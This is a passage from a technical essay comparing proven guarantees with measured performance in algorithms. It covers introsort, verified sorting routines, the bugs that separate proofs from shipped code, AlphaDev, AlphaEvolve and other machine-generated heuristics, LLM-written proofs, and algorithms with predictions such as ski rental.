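Such a condition can fail in a running system, as it did in Bro. Bro normally handled about 1,200 of the relevant packets a second, but under attack it handled only 24. As more packets arrived, the queue filled up and the operating system dropped the rest, which could not be recovered by having had spare capacity earlier.

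Sometimes a designer can enforce the time limit by giving up something less important. Daniel Bernstein's cache for internet address lookups stops after following a chain of 100 entries and treats the item as absent. This requires an extra lookup elsewhere but never produces a wrong address.

This argument is decisive when the constraint is hard and the bound is in real units of time, but it is much weaker elsewhere. Many service levels are statistical, such as a promise to answer 99.9 per cent of requests within 100 milliseconds. Algorithm B could meet such a promise, and measurements could support the claim that it does. An n log n bound also does not establish that a program meets a deadline until somebody works out how many milliseconds the steps take on the actual machine.

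### The price of protection

Even an engineer who thinks bad inputs are unlikely may want a guarantee if it requires little extra computation. For hash tables, Crosby and Wallach recommend universal hashing, a technique from 1979. The program picks a hash function at random from a family of functions when it starts. For any two different keys, the chance of a collision is below some small number ε. Adding a key to a table of n items therefore takes fewer than nε comparisons on average, whatever the keys are, as long as an attacker does not know which function the program picked.

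In two Perl scripts that did little except use hash tables, a universal hash function ran within 10 per cent of the speed of Perl's own, sometimes faster and sometimes slower. The gap was wider against the simplest hash functions. One that only combined the bytes of each key processed 50 megabytes a second, compared with 33 for a universal function. The gap grew much larger when the data was already in the processor's cache, though Crosby and Wallach consider this rare for data that has just arrived from a network.

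Introsort, which David Musser published in 1997, gives quicksort a worst-case limit on its running time. It relies on heapsort as a reserve. Heapsort arranges items in a tree where no item is larger than the one above it, then repeatedly removes the largest and repairs the tree. Each removal takes at most about 2 log₂ n comparisons, however the list was ordered. Heapsort is usually slower than quicksort, so introsort uses it only when quicksort is going badly:

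1. Set a depth limit of 2 log₂ n, with the logarithm rounded down. For a million items this is 38.
2. Leave any piece of about 16 items or fewer as it is for now.
3. If a larger piece has used up its depth limit, sort it with heapsort.
4. Otherwise split it around a pivot, as quicksort does, reduce the limit by one for both parts and treat each part in the same way.
5. Run insertion sort over the whole list. No item now has more than about 16 places to move.

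The splits at any one depth examine each item about once, so 38 levels need about 38 million comparisons for a million items. Heapsort adds at most about 40 million, and the final insertion sort at most about 16 million. The worst case is therefore roughly 100 million comparisons, whereas plain quicksort could need 500 billion. When the splits go well, the program never switches to heapsort, and its only extra work is keeping count of the depth.

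Nilay Vaish (2021), in *Add introsort to avoid O(n^2) behavior*, measured the effect of adding the depth limit to libc++, a C++ library from the LLVM compiler project. The time to sort a list of 262,144 items built to defeat quicksort fell from 16 seconds to about a twentieth of a second, or from about 61,000 nanoseconds per item to 210. In the same benchmark, very short lists took longer to sort, with four-item lists going from about 3 nanoseconds per item to 4.5. The Android version of Chrome also grew by about 120 kilobytes, because the compiler makes many separate copies of the routine.

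Google's engineers then checked how often real programs used the protection. They found that one in several thousand calls to std::sort reached heapsort, and that there was no statistically significant gain in speed overall. Supporters of measured performance can fairly cite this as evidence that the worst case seldom arises by accident. The case for introsort still holds, because the danger came from deliberate attacks and the depth limit added almost no overhead.

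### Proofs that a computer has checked

The guarantees so far rest on arguments that people have checked by hand. Proof assistants are programs that check every step of a proof mechanically, and two projects have applied them to fast sorting routines. In *Efficient Verified Implementation of Introsort and Pdqsort*, Lammich (2020) first proved that an abstract version of each algorithm, working on ideal lists and numbers of any size, returns exactly the original items in sorted order. He then replaced the lists and numbers with arrays and 64-bit integers, and proved that each replacement preserved the result. An ordinary compiler turns the resulting low-level code into machine instructions.

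Pdqsort is a more elaborate relative of introsort. It recognises lists that are already in order, moves a few items after a very uneven split to break up any pattern, and switches to heapsort after too many such splits. Lammich compared both verified routines with the originals on 100 million integers and 10 million strings, in more than 20 kinds of order and on two machines. The running times differed by less than 20 per cent, except in one unexplained case where verified pdqsort was slower on sorted integers. Random variation alone reached 17 per cent. He switched off one of pdqsort's optimisations for integers in both versions because he had not yet verified it.

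Lammich spent about 100 hours on introsort and 30 more on pdqsort. Another project soon used his routines to replace a simple quicksort that had made a logic-solving program run out of stack memory.

Beckert, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, verified a single-core Java version of a faster and more complicated algorithm, IPS⁴o. It divides a list into up to 256 buckets in one pass, where quicksort makes two parts, and belongs to the family of conventional methods that have competed with learned sorting. The researchers proved that their version sorts correctly, always finishes, changes no other memory and never produces a number too large for the machine to represent. On three processors, it sorted large lists of random numbers 1.33 to 1.83 times as fast as the standard Java routine. The standard routine was faster on lists already in order or nearly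 so, which it detects and handles separately.

The work took about four person-months, and the 900 lines of code needed about 2,500 lines of annotation. It also exposed a bug that could make the sort run forever on a list with one value repeated many times. Four person-months is very little effort for a routine in the standard library of a major programming language, though it would be a lot for a program that a single company will use for a year.

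Neither project proved a limit on running time. Lammich lists the n log n bound as future work, and Beckert and colleagues prove only that the sort terminates. The mechanical proofs therefore show that the output is correct, but the limit on running time still depends on arguments like the addition above.

### A conventional rival to learned hashing

A conventional method with a guarantee can also be the faster choice. Kraska and colleagues had proposed learned hash functions alongside their learned indexes, to spread keys more evenly and waste less memory. Stanford DAWN's *Don't Throw Out Your Algorithms Book Just Yet* (2018) proposed cuckoo hashing instead, which needs no training. Each key may go in either of two buckets. In this version each bucket has room for eight keys, and the program puts a new key in the emptier one. A lookup never checks more than two buckets, whatever keys the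 table holds.

The Stanford table took 36 nanoseconds per lookup and left 1 per cent of its slots empty. The learned versions took nearly twice as long and left between 5 and 20 per cent empty, even with fewer slots than keys. The lookup guarantee holds for any data, but insertions still need the precaution Crosby and Wallach recommend, because anyone who knew a fixed hash function could pick seventeen keys that all belong in the same two buckets, which hold only sixteen.

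The claim has held up less well outside hash tables. Thomas Neumann argued on the blog Database Architects (2017) that a simple curve through a few chosen points could replace the neural network in an index for sorted data. The benchmark *SOSD* (2019) included an index built on such curves, but found that learned indexes beat traditional ones in many cases. Neumann later co-wrote the benchmark by Marcus and colleagues, which reached the same conclusion for unchanging data held in memory.

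Learned indexes have more trouble when data changes often. *ALT Index A Hybrid Learned Index for Concurrent Memory Database Systems* reports that existing ones lost 68 to 93 per cent of their read-only performance when 32 threads mixed insertions equally with reads. That comparison does not show whether a B-tree would have done better. Conventional search also keeps improving. Boing Boing's *A computer scientist beat textbook binary search by more than 2x* (2026) described benchmarks by Daniel Lemire, who doubled the speed of binary search with processor instructions that compare eight values at once. The Stanford researchers said engineers should try the best conventional method first, not that learned indexes were a bad idea, and their advice still looks right.

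### When the shipped program differs from the proof

The main objection to this argument is that a proof applies to a mathematical description, which the program on the customer's machine may not match. For example, LLVM's *libc++ std::sort has O(n^2) worst case, standard mandates O(N log(N))* (September 2014) showed that libc++ violated the C++ standard. On a list of 6,400 items arranged to slow it down, its std::sort made about 5.26 million comparisons, while a rival library made 245,000. libc++'s programmers had begun work when the standard still required only good average performance.

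Orson Peters, who reported the fault, immediately supplied a fix, but a maintainer wanted benchmarks first to make sure it would not slow down ordinary sorts. The project closed the report in November 2021, after Vaish's change. For more than seven years, programmers who trusted the standard's guarantee had been using a sort whose worst case was quadratic. Nobody had proved anything about this code, so no proof had failed, but few users can tell a guarantee that somebody has checked from one that is only documented.

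Binary search failed in a different way. A textbook program finds the middle of a range by adding the lowest and highest positions and halving the sum. Java stores these positions as 32-bit integers, whose maximum is 2,147,483,647. If the positions are 1.2 billion and 1.6 billion, the sum of 2.8 billion wraps round to a negative number, and the program looks for an item at a position that does not exist. The standard proof of binary search is sound for whole numbers of any size, but it does not cover 32-bit arithmetic. Java's own library had the bug, and Lammich notes that many real mergesorts shared it. The bug appears only in lists of more than about a billion items, which few people had when the programmers wrote the code.

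TimSort, another Java sorting routine, keeps a stack of sorted runs that it has yet to merge. Its programmers calculated the stack's maximum size from a rule that their code did not always maintain, so on certain lists the stack overflowed and the program stopped with an error. Researchers found the fault only when they tried to prove the routine correct. Beckert and colleagues point out that the researchers showed that the repaired version raises no such errors, but did not prove that it sorts.

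These three programs had no machine-checked proof when they shipped. A harder test is software that did. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and has to keep them consistent when messages go astray, and in two of the systems when machines crash too. The researchers found 16 bugs:

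| Where they lay | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the proven code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved state before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption at the wrong moment could make a tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specification, the statement of what the system should do | 2 | A check in a Chapar test program repeated a condition the program had just tested, so it always passed |
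| Verified protocols | 0 | None, after more than eight months of searching |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the shim layer made servers crash or hang, a serious failing in systems meant to stay available. One crash occurred in a function that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. The proof covered the function's result, but the function ran out of stack memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

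The absence of bugs in the protocols is nonetheless impressive, because protocols are notoriously hard to write. Fonseca and colleagues also looked at known bugs in mature systems without proofs and found many in the protocols. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, called this the wrong comparison. He wanted to know which method yields the most reliable software for the same resources, which the study does not answer. The study also covers only three prototypes.

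Many developers verify only a design and then write the program by hand, which leaves a wider gap between the proof and the running code. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* argues that such a program is only as sound as its programmers' assumptions. Antithesis sells testing tools and so has an interest in this claim, but the cases of libc++ and binary search support it.

### What written assumptions are worth

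Defenders of proofs reply that a proof's assumptions are written down, where others can check them, while the assumptions behind a trained model are mostly implicit. The verified version of IPS⁴o accepts lists of up to 2³¹ − 256 items, a limit that a program can check with a single comparison before each sort. The proof tool also checks every addition and multiplication for overflow, which would have caught the fault in binary search. Written assumptions also helped Fonseca and colleagues. The bugs clustered in a few hundred lines where proven and unproven code met, so the researchers built a testing kit for that boundary, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

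A learned scheduler depends on future jobs resembling the ones it trained on. Its owners can state this assumption, but they cannot easily tell whether the current queue satisfies it. The scheduler also needs its own shim layer, because it has to read messages and save files like any other program. Most of the bugs in Fonseca's table could occur just as easily around a learned component, so they are no reason to prefer a trained model, even if they are grounds for distrusting the word "verified" on a product.

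The reply has limits, though, because people break written assumptions. A custom comparison passed to std::sort must be consistent, so that if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c. Enough shipped programs may break this rule to matter. *Revert the bitset sort optimization* (Dionne, 2023) withdrew a faster sorting method from libc++ because an inconsistent comparison could make it access memory outside the list. Checking the comparison on every pair of items would take far longer than the sort.

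Some assumptions are never written down. Verdi's proof left out stack memory, and one bug in Chapar came from a library function whose documentation omitted its behavior after an error. Other assumptions are written down, but people interpret them differently. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and it still passed verification. They called this a bug in the specification, but the developers answered that they had known about it and had never meant the specification to cover duplicates.

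Learned components also differ in how opaque they are. A learned index records the largest error of each of its models on the stored keys, and anyone can recheck those figures. The reply is therefore strongest against trained models that make decisions on their own, and much weaker against a model inside a conventional algorithm. The reply also works better for small components than for large ones. The complete specification of the verified Java sort is eight lines long, and a careful programmer can read it in a few minutes. A replicated database depends on far more, including what its disks, network and libraries do when something goes wrong, and most of the 16 bugs lay there.

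## Using learning to find code that is then checked

A team that uses machine learning to search for code before deployment can ship a product that contains no trained model, so the finished code spends no time on predictions. Nobody needs to understand the model that generated the code, because reviewers, tests and provers check only the code itself.

Supporters see checking learned code as a way to get the performance of learned algorithms without giving up guarantees. That depends on what the checks can establish. A few short routines can be tested completely. For most programs, a check rules out certain kinds of failure, and the rest of the case for using the program depends on measurements.

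### Building a sort one instruction at a time

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, turned the writing of short sorting routines into a single-player game. Their system, AlphaDev, learned to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards for good results. A game goes like this:

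1. AlphaDev starts with an empty program.
2. It adds one processor instruction. The instruction may copy a value, compare two values, or copy a value only if the last comparison had a particular result.
3. A test program runs the unfinished routine on a fixed set of short lists and compares the output with the correctly sorted lists.
4. AlphaDev receives a reward, which is higher for correct output and for a short or fast routine.
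5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the game reaches its limit on moves.

A neural network guides the search towards promising instructions. This guidance is necessary because the number of possible games is comparable to that in chess or Go, and one wrong instruction can ruin a whole routine.

The best human routines for this job are sorting networks, fixed sequences of steps that each compare two items and swap them if necessary. They contain no branches, which are points where a program chooses between two paths. AlphaDev found routines that sort three items in 17 instructions instead of 18, and five items in 42 instead of 46. For four items, it matched the human routine's 28.

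One of its savings applies when an earlier step has put two values in order, so that B ≤ C, and the routine must bring in a third value, A. The human version computes the smallest of A, B and C. Since C cannot be smaller than B, computing the smaller of A and B gives the same result with one fewer instruction. A reader can confirm this without knowing anything about the neural network that found it.

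Mankowitz and colleagues also found such routines without reinforcement learning, using a search that makes random changes to a program. When the search started from nothing, it did worse than AlphaDev, even though it examined up to 31 trillion programs and AlphaDev examined at most 12 million. When it started from a nearly optimal program, it found routines of similar speed for three, four and five items with less computation than AlphaDev. AlphaDev still did better on programs with branches.

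### When a finite test is a proof

There are infinitely many lists of three numbers, but AlphaDev's routines handle all lists with the same relative order in the same way. The routines only copy and compare values, without doing arithmetic on them, so the lists (3, 1, 2) and (900, −5, 17) produce the same comparison results and the same moves. A routine that sorts one therefore also sorts the other.

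A tester therefore needs just one list for each possible ordering. Three items have 13 orderings: six with all values different, six with exactly two values equal, and one with all three equal. A routine that passes all 13 tests sorts every list of three items. This argument relies on consistent comparisons, which some callers of std::sort do not provide.

The number of orderings grows very quickly, as Mankowitz and colleagues show in their supplement:

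| Items | Orderings, counting ties | Lists of zeros and ones |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 8 |
| 5 | 541 | 32 |
| 6 | 4,683 | 64 |
| 7 | 47,293 | 128 |
| 8 | 545,835 | 256 |

A computer can quickly run half a million tests on one finished routine. But AlphaDev had to repeat the tests for millions of candidates, which already slowed its training at six items.

The last column of the table relies on the zero-one principle, a classical theorem that a sorting network which sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort lists of any values. The principle fails for the wider class of programs that AlphaDev can write. The supplement prints a 26-instruction routine that correctly sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones but fails on (4, 3, 2, 1), so testing only zeros and ones would miss the error.

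The researchers restored the shortcut by proving that the zero-one principle holds if every conditional copy involves only values that lie between the two values last compared. They also found a version of this condition that a program can check using only zeros and ones. AlphaDev then searched only among programs that met the condition, a restriction that might exclude some of the fastest ones. With about as much computation as before, it could handle eight items instead of six.

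Even the repaired shortcut becomes impractical as lists grow. Sorting 20 items takes about a million tests to check, which is easy, but 64 items take about 18 billion billion. A library's sorting routine must also accept lists of any length, which no finite set of tests can cover. Showing that such a routine is correct requires a proof that covers every length, such as the machine-checked proof of introsort.

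AlphaDev's work on another routine shows how much weaker an ordinary test is. The VarInt routine in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for sending data between programs, turns a sequence of up to five bytes back into a number. AlphaDev found a version about three times as fast as the human one. Its correctness reward was based on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses, but five bytes can take about a trillion different values. Because the routine does arithmetic on its input, the argument about orderings doesn't apply, and correct answers on 80 inputs don't prove that the routine is correct on the rest.

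### How much the sorting library gained

Engineers translated AlphaDev's routines for three, four and five items from processor instructions into C++ and submitted them to libc++. Its reviewers accepted them, making this the first change to those routines in over a decade. A compiler turns the C++ back into instructions that may differ from the ones AlphaDev's test program ran, so the complete test has to be repeated on the translated version for the guarantee to hold. This is easy for routines this small. For five items, the engineers used a routine of 43 instructions rather than the shortest one, which had 42, because it gave faster C++.

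Mankowitz and colleagues reported gains of up to 70 per cent for lists of five items and about 1.7 per cent for lists of more than 250,000. The gap is unsurprising, since a large sort calls the short routines many times but spends most of its time in other code. They timed sorts of 262,144 items with three types of number on three processors, and the results ranged from 2.8 per cent faster to 1.2 per cent slower, with an average gain of about 1 per cent.

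The larger figure also probably overstates AlphaDev's contribution. AlphaDev's routine for four items was no shorter than the best human one, yet after the change the library took 57 to 75 per cent less time to sort four items. Most of that gain must therefore have come from replacing branching code with branchless code, which programmers already knew how to write. AlphaDev did produce correct routines that a major library adopted, but they were probably only modestly faster than a good sorting network would have been.

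### A formula for Google's clusters

Google DeepMind has since built AlphaEvolve, a more general system in which language models edit source code (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). An engineer supplies a working program, marks the part that may change and writes a function that scores any version. Google's Gemini models propose edits, the scoring function runs each edited program, and the highest-scoring programs go into a database that supplies examples for the next proposals.

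One of the programs it improved is part of Borg, the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs some processor capacity (CPU) and some memory. If a machine runs out of CPU while half its memory is free, that memory is stranded, because no further job can use it. A good scheduler therefore keeps CPU and memory use in balance.

For each machine, let c be the CPU the job needs divided by the CPU the machine has free, and let m be the same fraction for memory. The published rule is

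score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 4 CPUs and 8 gigabytes of memory, and two machines have room for it:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free before the job | 8 CPUs, 16 GB | 5 CPUs, 40 GB |
| c | 4/8 = 0.5 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| m | 8/16 = 0.5 | 8/40 = 0.2 |
| Score | −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3 | −(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 4) = −5.25 |
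| Free after the job | 4 CPUs, 8 GB | 1 CPU, 32 GB |

Machine A wins, and rightly, because the job would leave machine B with 32 gigabytes that a single CPU could hardly put to use.

The formula is simple enough to analyse further. The terms m/c and c/m add up to 2 when the two fractions are equal and to more when they differ. The other two terms, c and m, are each at most 1 on a machine that has room. So a machine where one fraction is four times the other scores below −4.25, while a balanced machine, where they are equal, scores at least −4. Among balanced machines, emptier ones score higher. A machine with 16 CPUs and 32 gigabytes free would score −2.5, which is higher than machine A's score.

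A reader can also find a fault in the function. If a job requests no CPU, c is zero and m/c divides by zero. The published version is in Python, where dividing ordinary numbers by zero would stop the function with an error. In a language that returns infinity, every machine would score minus infinity, and the rule could not choose between them. Borg may exclude such requests earlier or add a check that the published function leaves out. A reviewer can spot this possible problem by reading seven lines of code, whereas the same weakness in a neural network would be much harder to find.

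Novikov and colleagues call the resulting schedules "effectively correct by construction". Borg first works out which machines are available and able to run the job, and the evolved rule only ranks the machines on that list, so even a terrible score can't send a job to a machine without enough memory. Borg's older code, which AlphaEvolve did not change, enforces the capacity limit. Nothing in the design limits how badly the rule might pack the machines. The rule it replaced was also a heuristic, so Google probably gave up no guarantee when it switched.

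The evidence that the rule packs well is empirical. AlphaEvolve scored its candidates in a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centres. The team then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule, and the team installed it across the whole fleet. Measurements after the roll-out matched the simulator's results. The rule recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, says the rule had been in production for more than a year.

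These steps are sensible and in a good order, and a gain that lasts a year across a whole fleet is much stronger evidence than a benchmark. But all the figures come from Google, and only Google has the data needed to check them. Novikov and colleagues give an average without a range, so an outsider can't tell whether the rule ever did worse than the one it replaced for a day or in one data centre.

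They also explain why they chose this method over deep reinforcement learning, which would have put a neural network inside the scheduler. They report that the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, but they give no figures for the performance comparison. The other reasons are more persuasive because anyone who reads the formula can verify them.

Google's other uses of AlphaEvolve rely on different checks. One evolved rule chooses how to cut large matrix multiplications into tiles when Google trains its Gemini models. It sets the tile sizes without changing the underlying mathematics, so again it cannot make the result wrong. The engineers collected real matrix sizes, used half of them for the search and kept the other half for testing. The rule made the operation 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve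 also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's chips, and the design then had to pass verification that it still computed the same function.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. Anyone can expand the algebra to check that the method gives the right output for all such matrices and that it uses 48 multiplications.

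By May 2026 Google was describing AlphaEvolve as a core part of its infrastructure. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system found better cache replacement rules in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. The system also refined the rules by which Spanner, a Google database, merges its stored files, which cut write amplification, the ratio of data written to data the user asked to write, by 20 per cent. The update gives no new figure for Borg. These results are also Google's own, and they concern average efficiency in areas where engineers already used heuristics.

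### Rules written for one workload

Researchers outside Google have tried the same approach with published data. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) argue that no single rule suits every system, so software should write a new one for each workload. Their prototype, PolicySmith, uses a language model to write functions that score each item in a cache, and the cache evicts the item with the lowest score. PolicySmith tests 25 functions on a recorded sequence of requests, then gives the model the best two so far to generate 25 more. A search runs for 20 rounds and tries 500 functions in total. Eight searches cost about seven dollars in language-model fees.

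Each of the eight winning rules matched or beat 14 existing ones on the recording it came from. This is a weak test, because PolicySmith had picked each winner from 500 candidates using that same recording. Results on other recordings are more informative. Dwivedula and colleagues ran each rule on every recording in the same collection and counted how often it beat all 14 existing rules. The four rules from a collection of 105 recordings did so on 14 to 48 per cent of them. In a collection of 14 recordings, the range was 21 to 64 per cent.

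Those percentages are better than they look, because a rule no better than its 14 rivals would come first on only about 7 per cent of recordings. Something in the generated rules clearly carries over to other workloads. The paper's title is premature, however, because the best generated rule came second on average performance in both collections, behind GDSF, a human-written rule published in 1998.

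The winning rules are readable, but a programmer can't fully evaluate them by reading the code. One rule gives an item 20 points for each past request, then subtracts its age divided by 300 and its size divided by 500. A programmer can follow every line and see that the rule keeps small, popular, recent items, but can't tell why the divisors should be 300 and 500 or whether they would suit another company's cache. Some faults, such as a division by zero, are easy to find in readable code. It is harder to distinguish a good constant from one that happens to fit one week of requests.

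Bin packing is a stricter test of generalisation. Items arrive one at a time, and the program must put each into a bin of fixed capacity, using as few bins as possible. Best fit, a simple method that puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it, never needs more than 1.7 times the smallest possible number of bins. An evolved rule comes without such a guarantee, so a user who switches from best fit gives one up, a loss that Borg's engineers did not have to consider.

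FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved a packing rule on five example problems. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) recounts that the rule beat the best hand-designed heuristics on unseen problems from the same collection and from three related ones. But all four collections drew their items from the same distribution and differed only in how many they included. *Beyond the Hype* therefore tested five machine-written rules on large and much more varied sets of problems. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) reviews such benchmarks and reports that many evolved rules overfit and do badly outside narrow clusters of problems.

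Suppose a search for a bin-packing rule uses training problems in which bins hold 10 units and no item is smaller than 3. No item can fill a gap of 1 or 2 units, so the search will favour rules that open a new bin rather than leave such a gap. If items of 1 and 2 units later become common, they could fill those gaps, and the rule would open extra bins unnecessarily. No bin would be over capacity, so checking that each packing is valid would not reveal the problem.

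PolicySmith produced a similar result with a much stricter checker. Dwivedula and colleagues asked a language model for 100 congestion-control rules to run inside the Linux kernel, where they would decide how fast a computer sends data over a network. The kernel's verifier rejects such code unless it can establish that the code will finish and will use only permitted memory. It accepted 63 of the rules at the first attempt and another 19 after the language model revised them using the error messages. Missing checks for division by zero were among the most common faults.

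The researchers then ran the accepted rules on a simulated link of 12 megabits a second. The best used 98 per cent of the link's capacity and the worst 23 per cent, and average delays in the queue ranged from 2 to 40 milliseconds. All of these rules had passed the verifier. It had established that they would not crash the kernel, but a rule can be perfectly safe in that sense and leave three quarters of the network idle. (A guard that watches performance while the system runs could catch this later.)

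### Generating the proof along with the algorithm

*Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system that tries to use language models to write both algorithms and their proofs. Some agents act as researchers. They propose an algorithm, prove its properties and then write the code. Other agents act as reviewers and look for gaps in the proof, faults in the code and places where the two disagree. The work passes between the two groups until the reviewers are satisfied.

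Kulkarni tried Algorithmist on problems where testing alone could never be enough. One is differential privacy, a guarantee that a published result reveals very little about any single person. For any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's records, and for any set S of possible results, a private algorithm M must satisfy

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) in S) + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers. This condition covers every possible pair of data sets. An experiment can show that an algorithm breaks it, but no number of successful experiments can show that it always holds.

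In one task, Algorithmist had to extract common phrases from many people's text. The algorithm builds longer phrases from shorter ones, so at each length it must select which candidates to check. Algorithmist's version bases that selection only on the shorter phrases it has already released. Because those phrases are already public, reusing them reveals nothing new about anyone, and the proven privacy guarantee still holds. In tests on four data sets, the new version improved the usefulness of the output by between 5 and 84 per cent over the standard method, though this improvement is measured rather than proved.

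Algorithmist also found an error in a proof that Gopi and colleagues had published in 2020. It constructed a counterexample with three items, and a separate audit showed that the accompanying program did not provide the privacy claimed for it. The result is impressive, but it is also a reason for caution about Algorithmist's own proofs, which are reviewed by language models and written in ordinary mathematical prose, as the faulty published proof was. Kulkarni acknowledges that the reviewer panels provide no absolute guarantee of correctness. A user who needs certainty would still have to bring in an expert or translate the proof into a form that a proof assistant can check.

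Lehre (2026), in *Agentic Algorithm Design*, took the stricter route and had a proof assistant called Lean check every step. His system also attempts something that Lammich's verified sorting routines left for later, a machine-checked limit on cost. It designs randomised search algorithms, which try one candidate solution after another and learn only how good each one is. The cost is the number of candidates tried. For a class of problems F, the quantity to bound is

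max E[T(A, f)], taken over all problems f in F,

where T(A, f) is the number of tries algorithm A needs on problem f and E denotes the average over A's own random choices. Like the figure for randomly shuffled quicksort, such a bound holds for every input.

To prove such a bound, the language model has to invent a measure of the remaining distance to the solution, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then has to show three things about every step:

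- the distance falls by at least ε with probability p or more;
- the distance rises with probability at most p/2;
- the distance rises by more than ε with probability at most εp/4.

The falls contribute average progress of at least εp. Small rises undo at most εp/2 of it. Large rises undo at most εp/4, since the distance can never rise by more than 1. The average progress is therefore at least εp/4 per step, and because the distance starts at 1 or less, the expected number of steps is at most 4/(εp). With p = 1/100 and ε = 1/50, for example, the limit is 20,000. (A further condition, that a direct jump to the solution is always possible, ensures that the average is finite.)

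Lehre ran the system 15 times with leading language models on eight classes of problems, and 12 runs ended with a bound that Lean accepted. On one problem, the new algorithm needs on the order of n² tries, while a standard evolutionary method needs a number that grows exponentially with n. The step-by-step procedure was essential, because when Lehre asked for an algorithm and a proof in one go, the system copied the random search it had started from or left the proof unfinished. He never compared the algorithms by running them, and he suggests that machine-checked specifications can replace empirical evaluation in this kind of discovery.

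That conclusion holds for the quantity in his proof, but an engineer usually needs a different one. He counts tries and ignores any computation between them, so an algorithm could calculate for a year before each try without increasing the count. Only nine of the 12 successful runs produced a polynomial bound without exploiting this omission. The problems are also mathematical test cases chosen because researchers understand them well, and nobody has such a precise description of next month's jobs in a data centre.

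A program with fewer instructions may not run faster. In the supplement by Mankowitz and colleagues, instruction count and running time had a correlation of at least 0.98 for AlphaDev's routines without branches. For routines with branches, which accept lists of varying length, the correlation was 0.65 for lists of up to three items, about zero for up to four, and −0.68 for up to five, so the longer programs in that last group tended to be faster. In a programming-contest problem, AlphaDev's 29-instruction solution ran faster than the 13-instruction human one because it avoided slow multiplications. An engineer who chose a routine because it was proved correct and as short as possible could therefore have ended up with the slower program. Finding the faster one required timing the candidates, which Mankowitz and colleagues did on 100 machines.

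## Putting predictions inside algorithms with proven bounds

A trained model can run inside a deployed system in a limited role. It supplies a prediction, such as how long a job will take, and a conventional algorithm decides how to use it. Theorists design that algorithm so that they can prove a limit on how badly it performs, even if every prediction is wrong. Learned indexes also place a model inside a conventional search, but their builders can measure the model's error on every stored key in advance, which is impossible for predictions about the future.

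Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii describe the aims of this research programme, called algorithms with predictions. The algorithm treats the predictor as a black box, which might be a neural network or a simple rule of thumb, and the proof assumes nothing about the predictor's accuracy. The algorithm should perform close to optimally when the predictions are good and, ideally, no worse than a standard method without predictions when they are bad.

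Designers also have to choose what to predict. For a cache, the best possible eviction rule removes the page whose next request is furthest away. It is therefore enough to predict, at each request, when the program will next request the same page, rather than its whole future sequence of memory requests, which would be hopeless to predict.

### Consistency, robustness and smoothness

Let η be the error of the predictions, which each problem measures in its own way. Let c(η) be the largest ratio between the algorithm's cost and the optimal cost, over all inputs and all predictions with error η. Three properties describe how an algorithm uses its predictions:

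- Its consistency is c(0), the ratio when the predictions are exactly right.
- Its robustness is the smallest number γ for which c(η) ≤ γ at every η, however large.
- It is smooth if a small error adds only a small cost, for example if cost(A, x) ≤ β · cost(OPT, x) + s · η for some fixed β and s.

Binary search that starts from a predicted position comes close to achieving all three without a trade-off. It takes about 2 log₂ η checks when the prediction is η places off, so an error of 100 places means about 13 checks and an error of 1,000 means about 20. Ordinary binary search also needs about 20 checks on a million items, so at that size the prediction saves time if it lands within about a thousand places of the target.

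The prediction does not have to be that close every time, because the logarithm grows so slowly that a few large errors add little to the average number of checks. That average is at most 2 log₂ of the average error, so if a predictor is off by 100 places on average, the search averages no more than about 13 checks.

The worst case only doubles because no error can be larger than the list. Online problems often have no such limit on the error. The standard example is ski rental, the problem of whether to rent or buy something without knowing how long it will be needed. Suppose a company can rent a machine for £1 a day or buy it for £100. Without a prediction, it can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100, and it will always pay less than twice the optimum.

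A company that trusts its prediction buys at once if the prediction is 100 days or more, and otherwise keeps renting. Its cost is at most the optimum plus η, so this rule has a consistency of 1 and is smooth. But if the prediction is 10 days and the company needs the machine for 10,000, it pays £10,000 in rent for a machine it could have bought for £100. The ratio of its cost to the optimum grows without limit as the company needs the machine for longer, so the rule has no robustness.

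In *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar repair the rule with a setting λ between 0 and 1. If the predicted need is long, the company buys on day 100λ instead of day 1. If it is short, the company still buys on day 100/λ. With λ = 1/2, those are days 50 and 200:

| Prediction | Actual need | Company pays | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 100 days or more | £149 | £100 |
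| Long, wrong | 50 days | £149 | £50 |
| Short, wrong | 200 days | £299 | £100 |

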